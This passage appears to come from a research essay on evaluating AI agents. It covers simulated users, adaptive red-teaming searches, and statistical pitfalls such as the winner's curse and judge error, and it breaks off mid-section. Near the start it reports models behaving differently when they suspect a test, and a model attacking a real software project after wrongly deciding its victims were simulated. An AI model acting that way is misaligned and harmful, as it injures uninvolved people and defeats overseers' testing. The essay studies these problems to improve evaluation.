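Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models voiced suspicion of a test more often, in 17% to 21% of audits. A model can also suspect a test without saying so. More generally, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in models tested before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

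A little arithmetic shows what widespread suspicion could do to a failure count. Suppose a target suspects a test in a share $a$ of audits, fails at rate $f_s$ when it does, and fails at rate $f_n$ when it doesn't. The measured failure rate is

$$f = a f_s + (1 - a) f_n.$$

If $a$ were 0.95, a target that always behaved well when it suspected a test, and misbehaved half the time when it didn't, would have a measured failure rate of only 2.5%. Petri 2.0 ran 362 audits on each model, and at that rate of suspicion the target would not suspect a test in about 18 of them. If it had a 10% chance of failing in each of those 18, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing no failures.

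That is close to the worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can believe it without acting differently. The gap between $f_s$ and $f_n$ is the important quantity, but there is little evidence on it for the newest models. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 on this point. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found that suspicion of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

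Suspicion may have had only a small effect on how older models behaved. Anthropic's changes in Petri 2.0 roughly halved the signs of suspicion in Claude models, and most targets misbehaved about as often as before. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, concerning behaviour rose for three of the four targets when suspicion fell, as expected if suspicion had been holding it back. But both teams also changed the scenarios, so neither result isolates the effect of suspicion.

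Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided on invalid grounds that its victims were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. An agent that mistakes a real company for a test could harm that company in the same way.

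## How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Simulated customers can behave unlike real ones. A real customer who wants to return a purchase may open the chat with just a first name and the word "return". A language model playing the same customer tends to give her full name, email address, order number and order date in one polite message, so the agent doesn't need to ask for anything. TIPER and StressSim push their simulated users away from this helpful default, but neither bases its search on records of how real people behave.

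### People in the simulated user's place

In the most direct comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in the original τ-bench. They read the simulated user's instructions, chatted with a GPT-5.2 agent and then rated it. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which shows how much groups of people differ from one another. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

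The User-Sim Index, which Xie and colleagues also used for TIPER, turns the comparison into a score from 0 to 100. It is the average of six components. Four of them describe behaviour, using features that a program counts in the user's messages. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the match is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so the match on politeness is 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48%. The fifth component concerns the agent's success. It sorts the $N$ tasks into five groups by difficulty and averages the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people:

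$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\left|\hat{p}_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat{p}_{\text{human}}(b)\right|,$$

where $|S_b|$ is the number of tasks in group $b$. The sixth component compares the users' ratings of the agent. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of the 31 models. The column for people compares the human groups with one another.

| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
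|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Politeness, message length and similar features | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much the user reveals per message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | Emotion, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcome calibration | (1 − ECE) × 100 | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Answers to the survey | 97.4 | 74.3 |
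| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style accounts for about 42% of DeepSeek's shortfall on the index, yet the agent's success with DeepSeek's simulated users differs from its success with people only slightly more than it differs between two groups of people. The index can therefore be low for reasons that matter little to a particular test. It can also be too high, because it represents each behavioural feature by a single value for the whole population. A thousand identical users with average politeness would match people on politeness as well as a realistic mixture of rude and polite users would.

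The simulators were wordier and more uniform than people. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also expressed doubt twice as often as people did. It changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and it was less likely to complain. UserLM, a small model trained on the user's side of real chatbot conversations, included nearly twice as many identifiers in each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. These counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns.

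The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode". It succeeded less often with UserLM and three other specialised models than with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the role. Some of the failures with people may have the same cause, because the participants were acting out written instructions and could forget part of them, in which case the agent would fail the database check.

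The participants' ratings are also relevant to every test that uses a database check. Participants said that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. They therefore rated passes and failures as successful about equally often. The check can still be right, because a customer can't see the database and may not notice a wrong refund, but it is a poor measure of the customer's experience. Ratings from the simulator didn't solve this problem, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again.

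### Chatbot users with their own tasks

To study people who weren't acting, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, collected about 1,000 real chatbot conversations on subjects from nutrition to job applications. They gave a summary of each user's task to seven simulators and compared the simulated conversations with the real ones on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, personal information, knowledge and errors.

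Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as a human user and 2,102 when given a persona written for the task. The simulated users tended to give more positive feedback and reveal more about themselves, and they often expressed joy. They also usually made fewer grammar errors. A grammar checker found errors in GPT-4o mini's and Gemma 3's messages at less than a third of the human rate, although GPT-5.2 without a detailed persona slightly exceeded that rate.

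The detailed personas widened the gap between simulated and real users in how they reveal personal information. On a measure of this gap, GPT-5.2's distance from real users rose from 58.0 with the generic persona to 91.5 with the detailed one, and the distances for GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 rose by about 30 points. A persona that mentions a diagnosis, a job and two children apparently encourages the model to bring them all up, whereas real people mostly keep such details to themselves.

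UserLM's User-Sim Index was only 62.0, but it came closest to real users on most measures in this comparison. It had an advantage here because some of the test conversations came from WildChat, which it was trained on. The tasks also differed, since an open-ended chat requires less of the simulator than a τ-bench task, where the user has to remember assigned facts and constraints. Even in chat, UserLM failed to reproduce some habits of particular groups, such as job applicants' references to past clients and co-workers.

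### Changing only the simulator

Simulators also differ from one another enough to change an agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changed only the model playing the user. The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 with GPT-5.4 mini to 0.796 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent scored at least 0.720 with each of the other six simulators, so GPT-5.4 mini accounts for half of that range.

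Jain and Sandhu also checked whether each simulated user followed the benchmark's instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six criteria per task and graded the conversations against them. A user had to meet every criterion to pass. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the user had failed at least one criterion.

The simulated users' most common error was giving information before the agent asked for it. This happened 480 times and lowered the agent's success rate by an average of only 4.3 points, while departing from the goal happened 134 times and lowered it by 51.5 points. But in successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average when the user volunteered too much, so it received full credit for less work. Such errors can't be detected from the reward. In telecom, the agent scored 0.947 whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini simulated the user,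 although Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 73.7%.

The judge missed some errors. A program found 54 telecom conversations in which the simulated user had skipped a required action on their phone, but the judge passed 23 of these conversations on every criterion. The criteria also measure how well simulated users follow their instructions rather than how realistic they are. For example, τ-bench tells its users to reveal information gradually, but some real customers put everything in their first message.

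A simulator can also express a persona too weakly for it to have much effect. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 assistants with simulated users who had the same tasks but different needs. The "concise planner" is a traveller who wants compact replies, plain language and a short recap before any decision. When GPT-6 Luna played her, it voiced only 8.6% of these needs on average, and the assistants' task scores were just 1.4 points lower than with a neutral traveller. A sceptical traveller who wants comparisons voiced 98.7% of his needs, and scores fell by 24.1 points. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that assistants cope well with concise planners, even though the simulator rarely expressed that persona's needs.

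In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol played the traveller instead of Luna. All 360 of its conversations with a persona contained at least one need that the judge could score, compared with 186 to 294 in each run with Luna. Deng and colleagues leave this run out of their main comparison because it was only one run, it used a different assistant (Claude Opus 5.5), and GPT-5.6 Sol also replaced Luna as the judge. TIPER offers a cleaner example, since its telecom personas lost most of their effect when another model played them.

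Simulated users seem less likely to show difficult traits than cooperative ones. In medical consultations, an informed patient who readily shared information displayed the assigned traits in 81% of the cases where the conversation gave an opportunity. A guarded, impatient patient who knew little medicine did so in 18%. In many of the remaining cases, the patient's behaviour fit the description without showing the trait, which a check for contradictions would miss. About 96% of the simulated users in the other five domains passed that kind of check.

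### PPol: evolving personas towards human data

PPol, the method from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, uses human conversations to correct these habits. It evolves a Python program that writes personas:

1. The program reads a task and a list of behaviours, which at first contains terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. A language model proposes a group of users together and switches each behaviour on or off for each user.
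2. The model expands every proposal into instructions about manner, leaving the user's goal and facts alone.
3. Each user talks with the agent. The system reduces the user's messages to 19 numbers, such as words per message and the rate of clarifying questions.
4. A fitness score compares these numbers with those from human conversations.
5. One model criticises the most and least human-like conversations, and another uses the criticism to rewrite the program, including the list of behaviours.

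The fitness score has two parts:

$$\text{fitness} = \lambda_h P + \lambda_b B, \qquad \lambda_h + \lambda_b = 1.$$

$P$ is the average probability that a user is human, according to a classifier trained to tell people from the default simulator. A search could satisfy this classifier with one odd style that happens to fool it. $B$ guards against that by measuring how well the simulated users cover the human data. Let $H$ be the set of people, $F$ the set of simulated users, $D$ the average distance between two people, and $d(x, Y)$ the distance from $x$ to the nearest member of $Y$. Then

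$$B = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{1}{2D}\left[\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} d(h, F) + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} d(f, H)\right]\right).$$

Suppose the only feature is words per message, and three people average 4, 8 and 20 words. The average distance between them is 10.7. If every simulated user averages 8 words, the people are 4, 0 and 12 words from the nearest simulated user, and $B$ is 0.75. Simulated users at 4, 8 and 20 words would raise $B$ to 1. Adding a fourth at 60 words would lower it to 0.53, because no person in the data writes messages nearly that long. PPol therefore rewards variety only within the range of people in its data.

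The weight on coverage and the number of users per task both grow during the search. To avoid settling on one kind of program too early, PPol keeps a *MAP-Elites* archive, a grid with human-likeness on one axis and coverage on the other. Each cell holds the fittest program with that combination. The archive can therefore keep both a program that produces a few very convincing styles and one that produces more varied but less convincing users, and later changes can start from either.

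On unseen retail tasks with Qwen3-Next as the user, human-likeness rose from 0.11 to 0.78, compared with 0.95 for people. Coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.60, close to the human level of 0.61. In a blind test with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the user, 16 annotators read 87 retail conversations and judged whether the customer was a person. They judged PPol's users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the default simulator's users. They judged real people to be human only slightly more often than PPol's users. The classifier's probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the annotators' judgments, so the fitness score is only a moderate predictor of whether readers will think a user is human.

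### CUE: comparing the agent's failures

A simulated user can sound human and still be a poor guide to how an agent performs with real people. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, therefore tested whether agents succeed and fail with simulated users as they do with people. Their method, calibrated user embeddings (CUE), learns from about 170,000 conversations. During training, a language model compares what a person wrote with what four simulators would have written at the same point, and with what other people wrote. The model then turns the differences into instructions for imitating that person.

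In CUE, an encoder learns to represent each conversation as a list of numbers, and a decoder learns to turn those numbers into instructions. CUE can then imitate the user in a recorded conversation or generate new lists to simulate new users. The word "calibrated" describes CUE's aim. The training data contain no information about whether an agent succeeded.

The test used human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between that rate and the success rate with simulated users. CUE imitated recorded users, while PPol worked only from the task.

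| Model playing the user | No persona | PPol | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 12 |

In every row, PPol was further from the human result than using no persona. With Llama, the rate was 45 points away from the human 61%. It must have been lower, since a rate can't exceed 100%, so PPol's users must have been much harder than people. Yet they seemed more human. With GPT-5.4 Mini, a judge model's score for telling simulated users from people fell from 0.44 without a persona to 0.09 with PPol (lower is better). Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Their prompt describing the human habits they had found moved some features closer to people, but the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the error in success rates grew.

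PPol's fitness score doesn't reward matching the agent's success rate, so a mismatch doesn't mean PPol failed at its own task. Its personas may also be useful for training. A small agent trained partly on PPol conversations succeeded in 25.0% of test tasks with four kinds of difficult user, compared with 21.3% for one trained only on the default simulator. With 40 tasks per kind, the difference is about six successes in 160.

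CUE did better than PPol in all three rows, but it beat the plain simulator only with Gemini. Imitating a recorded user is also easier than predicting a new customer's behavior, because the encoder has already read the whole conversation. The τ-bench comparison covers a single agent, GPT-5.2, so we can't tell from it whether CUE would rank several agents as people would. In a collection of casual conversations, 81% of CUE's users had a writing style close to a real person's, more than for any other method. But CUE covered less of the range of real people than UserLM did, since only 69% of them had a simulated user with a similar style, compared with 78% for UserLM.

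PPol's fitness score, the τ-bench test of CUE and the User-Sim Index all rely on the same set of human conversations. The participants were mostly English speakers in the United States, and none of them had a real flight or refund at stake.

### Persona Generators: covering users who could exist

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, object to matching simulated users to the population. A simulation that copies the most common users will contain few unusual ones, and they argue that unusual users often cause the critical failures. They instead propose *support coverage*, which means including the full range of possible attitudes and preferences, however rare.

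Like PPol, their system evolves a program that writes personas. It first turns a short description, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, into a few dimensions like budget and diet. The program then writes 25 personas, who answer a questionnaire, and six measures score how widely and evenly their answers spread. One measure penalises the largest region with no answers, and another compares the answers with an ideal even spread. A rare combination of answers therefore counts as much as a common one, whereas PPol's score would penalise it if the human data contained nothing similar.

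The personas were fairly realistic. When 100 of them took a standard personality test, 98% of their results fell within the range of results from 1,000 real people. They covered 62.9% of the human distribution, more than a set of personas based on US census-style statistics (51.5%) but far less than a fresh sample of real people (91.1%). Language models tend to give agreeable answers whatever the persona, so using personas that describe a representative population isn't enough to get representative answers.

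Paglieri and colleagues also had the personas react to two invented products. For a meal delivery plan costing $140 a week, the personas raised problems such as a shared fridge with too little space and older customers who order by landline. The personas found 76.9% of all the problems found by any of the compared methods. Personas from a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten for diversity in one pass, without an evolutionary search, found 73.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The lead was clearer for the second product, a relocation assistant, at 78.9% to 73.7%. These percentages leave out any problem that only a real customer would have noticed.

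The search optimised answers to questionnaires, and the system wiped each persona's memory after every question. A persona that gives hostile answers to single questions may still become agreeable over ten turns with a helpful agent.

### Typical users or possible ones

Simulating typical users is most useful when a company wants to know how an agent will perform. Zhou and colleagues argue that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator, and that claims about real users need to be checked with people. Simulating typical users also helps a developer decide what to fix. An agent that asks every customer for a full list of requests before acting would avoid some of the failures TIPER found, but it would add a question to every conversation. Whether the extra question is worthwhile depends on how many customers mention their requests one at a time.

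The main argument for simulating possible users, and not only typical ones, is that a large service will encounter even rare behavior many times. Suppose one customer in 1,000 behaves in a way that makes the agent cancel the wrong booking. A test with 500 simulated users who perfectly represent real customers has only a 39% chance of including such a customer, while a service with a million conversations a month will encounter about 1,000 of them. Some faults are also clear without an estimate of how often they occur. In DIVERT, a simulated customer invented an insurance confirmation number and the agent accepted it, which was a mistake however rare such lies may be.

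Paglieri and colleagues suggest that if a set of personas covers everyone, a tester can weight it afterwards to match any population. This would work in principle, but the tester would need to know how common each kind of user is, and finding that out usually requires the same human data the method was meant to avoid. The method also needs nearly complete coverage, and their best generator falls some way short of that.

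The adaptive searches in TIPER and StressSim look for faults, and a fault is real if a competent agent would have handled the same customer. The right standard for their simulated users therefore seems to be whether such a person could exist. Checking this requires a stricter test than a language model's opinion. In the meal delivery experiment, personas consisting only of a name had the highest plausibility score, 4.96 out of 5, and found 15.7% of the problems. A plausibility judge can easily prefer bland users, and might pass the StressSim customer who barely reacts when the agent moves her restaurant booking to the wrong day.

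Records of real conversations would be better evidence. If a company finds that its agent fails with simulated customers who mention a second passenger late in the conversation, it can search its logs for real customers who did the same. Finding any would show that such customers exist, and their number would give a first estimate of how typical they are.

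## What failure counts from changing tests can show

Suppose an adaptive search runs 300 conversations with the airline's assistant, and the assistant fails in 120 of them. People may use that count to answer four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Can this failure happen? | One valid conversation, correctly judged, preferably with a rerun that fails the same way |
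| How often does it happen in use? | The failure rate with each kind of customer, and how common each kind is |
| Which of two models fails less? | The same tests, number of attempts and standard of judging for both |
| Has a model improved? | The old and new versions run on the same tests, which nobody used to make the repair |

An adaptive search is best at answering the first question. Once the assistant has cancelled the wrong booking in a valid conversation, the tester knows that it can make this mistake, however many attempts the search needed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. *CART* (2026), a paper on adaptive red teaming, reports more failures than a fixed set of tests produced, but warns that these results do not estimate failure rates in deployment.

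### When a search finds no failures

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Suppose five separate campaigns of 300 conversations each find no failures. If all 1,500 conversations were independent, the tester could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.2%. But only the five campaigns are independent, so at the same confidence the tester can say only that a sixth would have less than a 45% chance of finding a failure.

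A clean result also means little if the search is bad at finding failures. Kaur therefore recommends trying it on a model known to have the fault. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the search reports a failure in a faulty model and $q_0$ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. A clean search multiplies the odds that the model is faulty by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If $q_1 = 0.9$, a clean result cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value when $q_0 = 0.1$, but only to two thirds when $q_0 = 0.85$. The investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues tested on models with planted habits found the habit in about a third of its runs, so a clean result from a search with that success rate would lower the odds by a third at most.

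The same reasoning applies when a search succeeds. TIPER lowered the average score for every combination of model and domain that Xie and colleagues tried. If a search finds problems in every model, finding them in one more is little evidence of whether that model is worse than the others.

### The hardest of twenty harmless personas

Suppose a tester writes twenty personas that have no effect on the assistant. Each persona plays the customer in ten tasks, and the assistant has an 80% chance of solving each task. The assistant will score low with some personas by chance. The lowest of the twenty scores will average about 5.5 out of 10, so the "hardest" persona will seem to lower the assistant's success rate by about 25 percentage points.

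This is the *winner's curse*: the best of several noisy results usually owes part of its lead to luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. For $K$ candidates, when the scores have roughly bell-shaped errors, the winner's lead is too large by about

$$\kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

Here $e$ is the standard error of one candidate's score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for twenty. In the example, $e$ is 12.6 points and $s$ is zero, which gives 24 points, close to the exact figure. With 100 tasks per persona, this false effect would shrink to about 7.5 points. If the personas really differed, with $s$ also 12.6 points, the hardest one would seem to lower the score by 33 points more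 than the average persona does, and half of that difference would be real.

Running new conversations with the chosen persona on the same ten tasks brings its score back to about 8, because its low score was due to chance. New conversations aren't enough when a persona's effect depends on the task. If each persona lowers the success rate to 60% on a random half of all tasks and raises it to 100% on the other half, no persona is harder overall, but the lowest of twenty scores still averages about 5.5. The persona with that score will tend to be one that happens to make many of the ten tasks difficult. New conversations on those tasks would give about 7.4, and only held-out tasks would bring the score back to 8. TIPER's final measurement used held-out tasks. StressSim's reused the same tasks, which is enough for its narrower claim that each task has a user who makes the target unreliable.

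Hu and Tang measured the effect in the opposite kind of search, where a model rewrites its own instructions to do better. Small Qwen models kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a set of questions reused in every generation. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, the method that TIPER adapts. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's own scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on one classification task, but the real gain was 19.2. On another, they implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. TIPER typically ranks its personas on more conversations, about 60, so its error is probably smaller. Still, these results show why its ranking scores wouldn't be safe to publish.

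Luck can also misdirect the rest of a search. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search for better software around a language model. Three accepted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the search chose them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on new runs. A lucky score sets too high a standard for later candidates, so the search may reject one that is just as good. The remedy was to measure each accepted version again before comparing later candidates with it. A persona search has the same problem with low scores, since a persona that scored low by luck can make an equally difficult successor look easy.

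### Reusing the same tasks for many rounds

If the tester chose all twenty personas in advance, an ordinary correction for multiple comparisons would account for chance results. But in an adaptive search, each round's results determine the next round's personas. Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that even a held-out set becomes misleading once its results influence what the analyst tries next.

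Their remedy is to limit what the analyst learns. The analyst can explore one set of data freely but can consult the held-out set only through a program. If a finding holds up there, the program only confirms it. Otherwise, it gives a figure with random noise added. A persona search could work similarly, with the planner reading every transcript from the search tasks but receiving only "accept" or "reject" from the ranking tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses similar restricted feedback for agents that revise themselves.

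This requires a larger test set. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can lead a planner to any of $2^{15}$, or 32,768, different personas. For a persona chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, implies that about 150 independent conversations are enough to be 95% sure that chance has not lowered the score by 10 points or more. To be equally sure for all 32,768 possibilities, the tester needs about 670. The tester would have to guard against far more possibilities if the planner could also read the scores and transcripts.

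In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) tested how much the type of feedback matters. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the leaderboard's responses to build a final combination. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, in 48.5% of trials the final combination came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard revealed task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one dominated, this happened in 95.2% of trials.

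TIPER compares personas task by task in much the same way, but it tests far fewer candidates and isn't designed to mislead. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. The attack is therefore a reason to keep a final set of tasks out of the search, but it doesn't show that every reused set gives badly wrong results.

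A fair score for the winning persona doesn't measure how well the search would do if someone ran it again. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for searches that tune prompts. A single search with a held-out test can support the claim that a particular persona lowers the score by 20 points, but it takes several complete searches to support the claim that the search method finds personas with that effect.

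### From a rare persona to a failure rate in use

To estimate how often an assistant fails in use, a tester has to weight each kind of customer by how common it is. If a share $w_j$ of customers are of kind $j$ and the assistant fails a share $f_j$ of their conversations, the overall failure rate is

$$f = \sum_j w_j f_j.$$

Suppose the assistant fails in 60% of conversations with a persona that describes one customer in 2,000, and in 2% of conversations with everyone else. The overall failure rate is 0.0005 × 0.6 + 0.9995 × 0.02, or about 2.03%. Despite its high failure rate, the persona accounts for only 300 of the about 20,300 failures expected in a million conversations.

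The weight is usually the less certain number. If the airline knows only that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 customers are of this kind, the persona accounts for between 60 and 6,000 failures per million. Running the persona a thousand more times would hardly narrow that range.

The direct approach is to draw test conversations from something close to real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Deployment Simulation as doing this, but losing precision when a behaviour is rare. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 30,000 independent conversations to have at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

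*Importance sampling* needs fewer test conversations. The tester includes rare cases more often and then reduces their weight in the result. If half of the test conversations use a persona that describes one customer in 2,000, each of those conversations gets a weight of 0.0005 / 0.5, or 0.001. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the idea to harmful replies by sampling from a less safe model and reweighting the results. An ordinary adaptive search can't use this correction, because nobody knows how likely the planner was to write each persona.

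The method can fail badly when the test rarely includes customers who account for many of the failures, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose 2% of real customers are of another kind, and the assistant fails with them 10% of the time. They contribute 0.2% to the overall failure rate, more than six times as much as the persona the tester was worried about. If only 1 in 1,000 test conversations includes them, each of those conversations has a weight of 20. In a test of 500 conversations, the estimate of their contribution will usually be zero, but a single failure would make it 4%.

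Eshra and colleagues show that a search can adapt and still estimate probabilities. Their method, RARETRAP, starts with random prompts and keeps the share that produced the most extreme replies. It then generates new prompts whose replies are at least as extreme, keeps the top share of those, and so on. If each stage keeps a tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. They estimated the chance of extremely long or repetitive replies with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution over pieces of text, and they say the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. To use the method for simulated customers, a tester would first need a realistic distribution of customers.

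Another option is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance that each test question produces the unwanted behaviour, then use the ten highest chances to forecast the highest among many more questions. They assume that $-\log(-\log p)$, where $p$ is the highest chance, rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in the number of questions. For example, if the riskiest question in 100 has a 1% chance and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 5% chance, the forecast is about 14% for 10,000 questions and 28% for 100,000.

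In one study that used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to help decide whether to worry, but too rough to compare two similar models. The method also assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution, which isn't true of personas found by searching for failures.

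### Comparing two models

The number of attempts alone can create a large difference between two failure rates. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported that one attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another on 31%. The first attack could choose from 392 responses to each request, while the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. In their experiment with an older Llama model, sending each request 50 times without any attack, at a very random sampling setting, succeeded on 83% of the requests. A search that tries 20 difficult users on a task therefore needs a comparison with an ordinary user who also gets 20 tries.

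Even with equal budgets, failure counts from separate searches aren't comparable, because each count depends on both how robust the model is and how well the planner happened to find its weaknesses. A *cross design*, which runs every model on the tests found against each model, helps separate these two effects. The table shows invented failure rates (%) for models A and B in new conversations.

| Model | Tests found against A | Tests found against B | Average |
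|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 37.5 |

Models A and B each fail 40% of the tests written for them, but B also fails 35% of the tests written for A, while A fails only 10% of those written for B. On this evidence, A is more robust, and the weaknesses found by the search against B are mostly particular to B. Results from the separate searches alone would make the two models look equally robust.

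Brown and colleagues ran questions written for one model on other models in this way, although they did so to study transfer. StressSim's transfer experiment also filled in part of such a table.

The average still depends on which models supplied the tests. Adding tests found against a close relative of A would probably make A look worse. Publishing the whole table lets readers see this dependence. Tests found against an unrelated third model give a more neutral comparison.

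An adaptive search that finds difficult tests can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to detect a difference between good models. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 independent tests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. The same formula gives about 155 per model for rates of 10% and 20%. However, a model that fails twice as often as another on hard tests may not fail twice as often in use.

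### When the judge makes mistakes

Using one judge for both models doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If $\alpha$ is the true failure rate, $t$ the share of real failures that the judge catches, and $u$ the share of good conversations that it wrongly fails, the measured rate is

$$m = t\alpha + u(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly fails 16% of its good replies. For the second model, it catches 90% of the failures and wrongly fails 30% of the good replies. The researchers also mention a real case in which two kinds of judge often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

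If people label a sample of conversations from each model, the tester can estimate $t$ and $u$ separately and solve for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{m-u}{t-u}.$$

An overall agreement figure isn't enough to show whether a judge ranks models correctly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the judge on ImpactBench agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the conversations the experts reviewed. The remaining errors mostly blur the differences between the ten models if they are spread evenly, but they can change a model's rank if they fall mainly on that model. Pombal and colleagues' results on self-preference suggest that errors often do fall unevenly. A second judge from another company is a better check than running the same judge again, which tests only whether its scores are stable.

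A search makes judge errors more harmful because it builds on them. Suppose the assistant fails 2% of conversations, and the judge catches 90% of those failures but wrongly fails 5% of the good conversations. About 73% of the reported failures are then false. A planner that builds on these reported failures will learn what causes the judge to make errors. The in-car test by Negi and colleagues may have had this problem, since its judge seems to have counted some proper refusals of dangerous requests as failures. There is little direct evidence on how often searches for difficult users exploit a judge's errors. A tester can guard against this by scoring the final conversations with a judge that the search never used, and by having people read some of the failures.

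### A design for repeated rounds

Suppose the airline changes its assistant every month and wants to know whether it is improving. A sound programme would have six parts.

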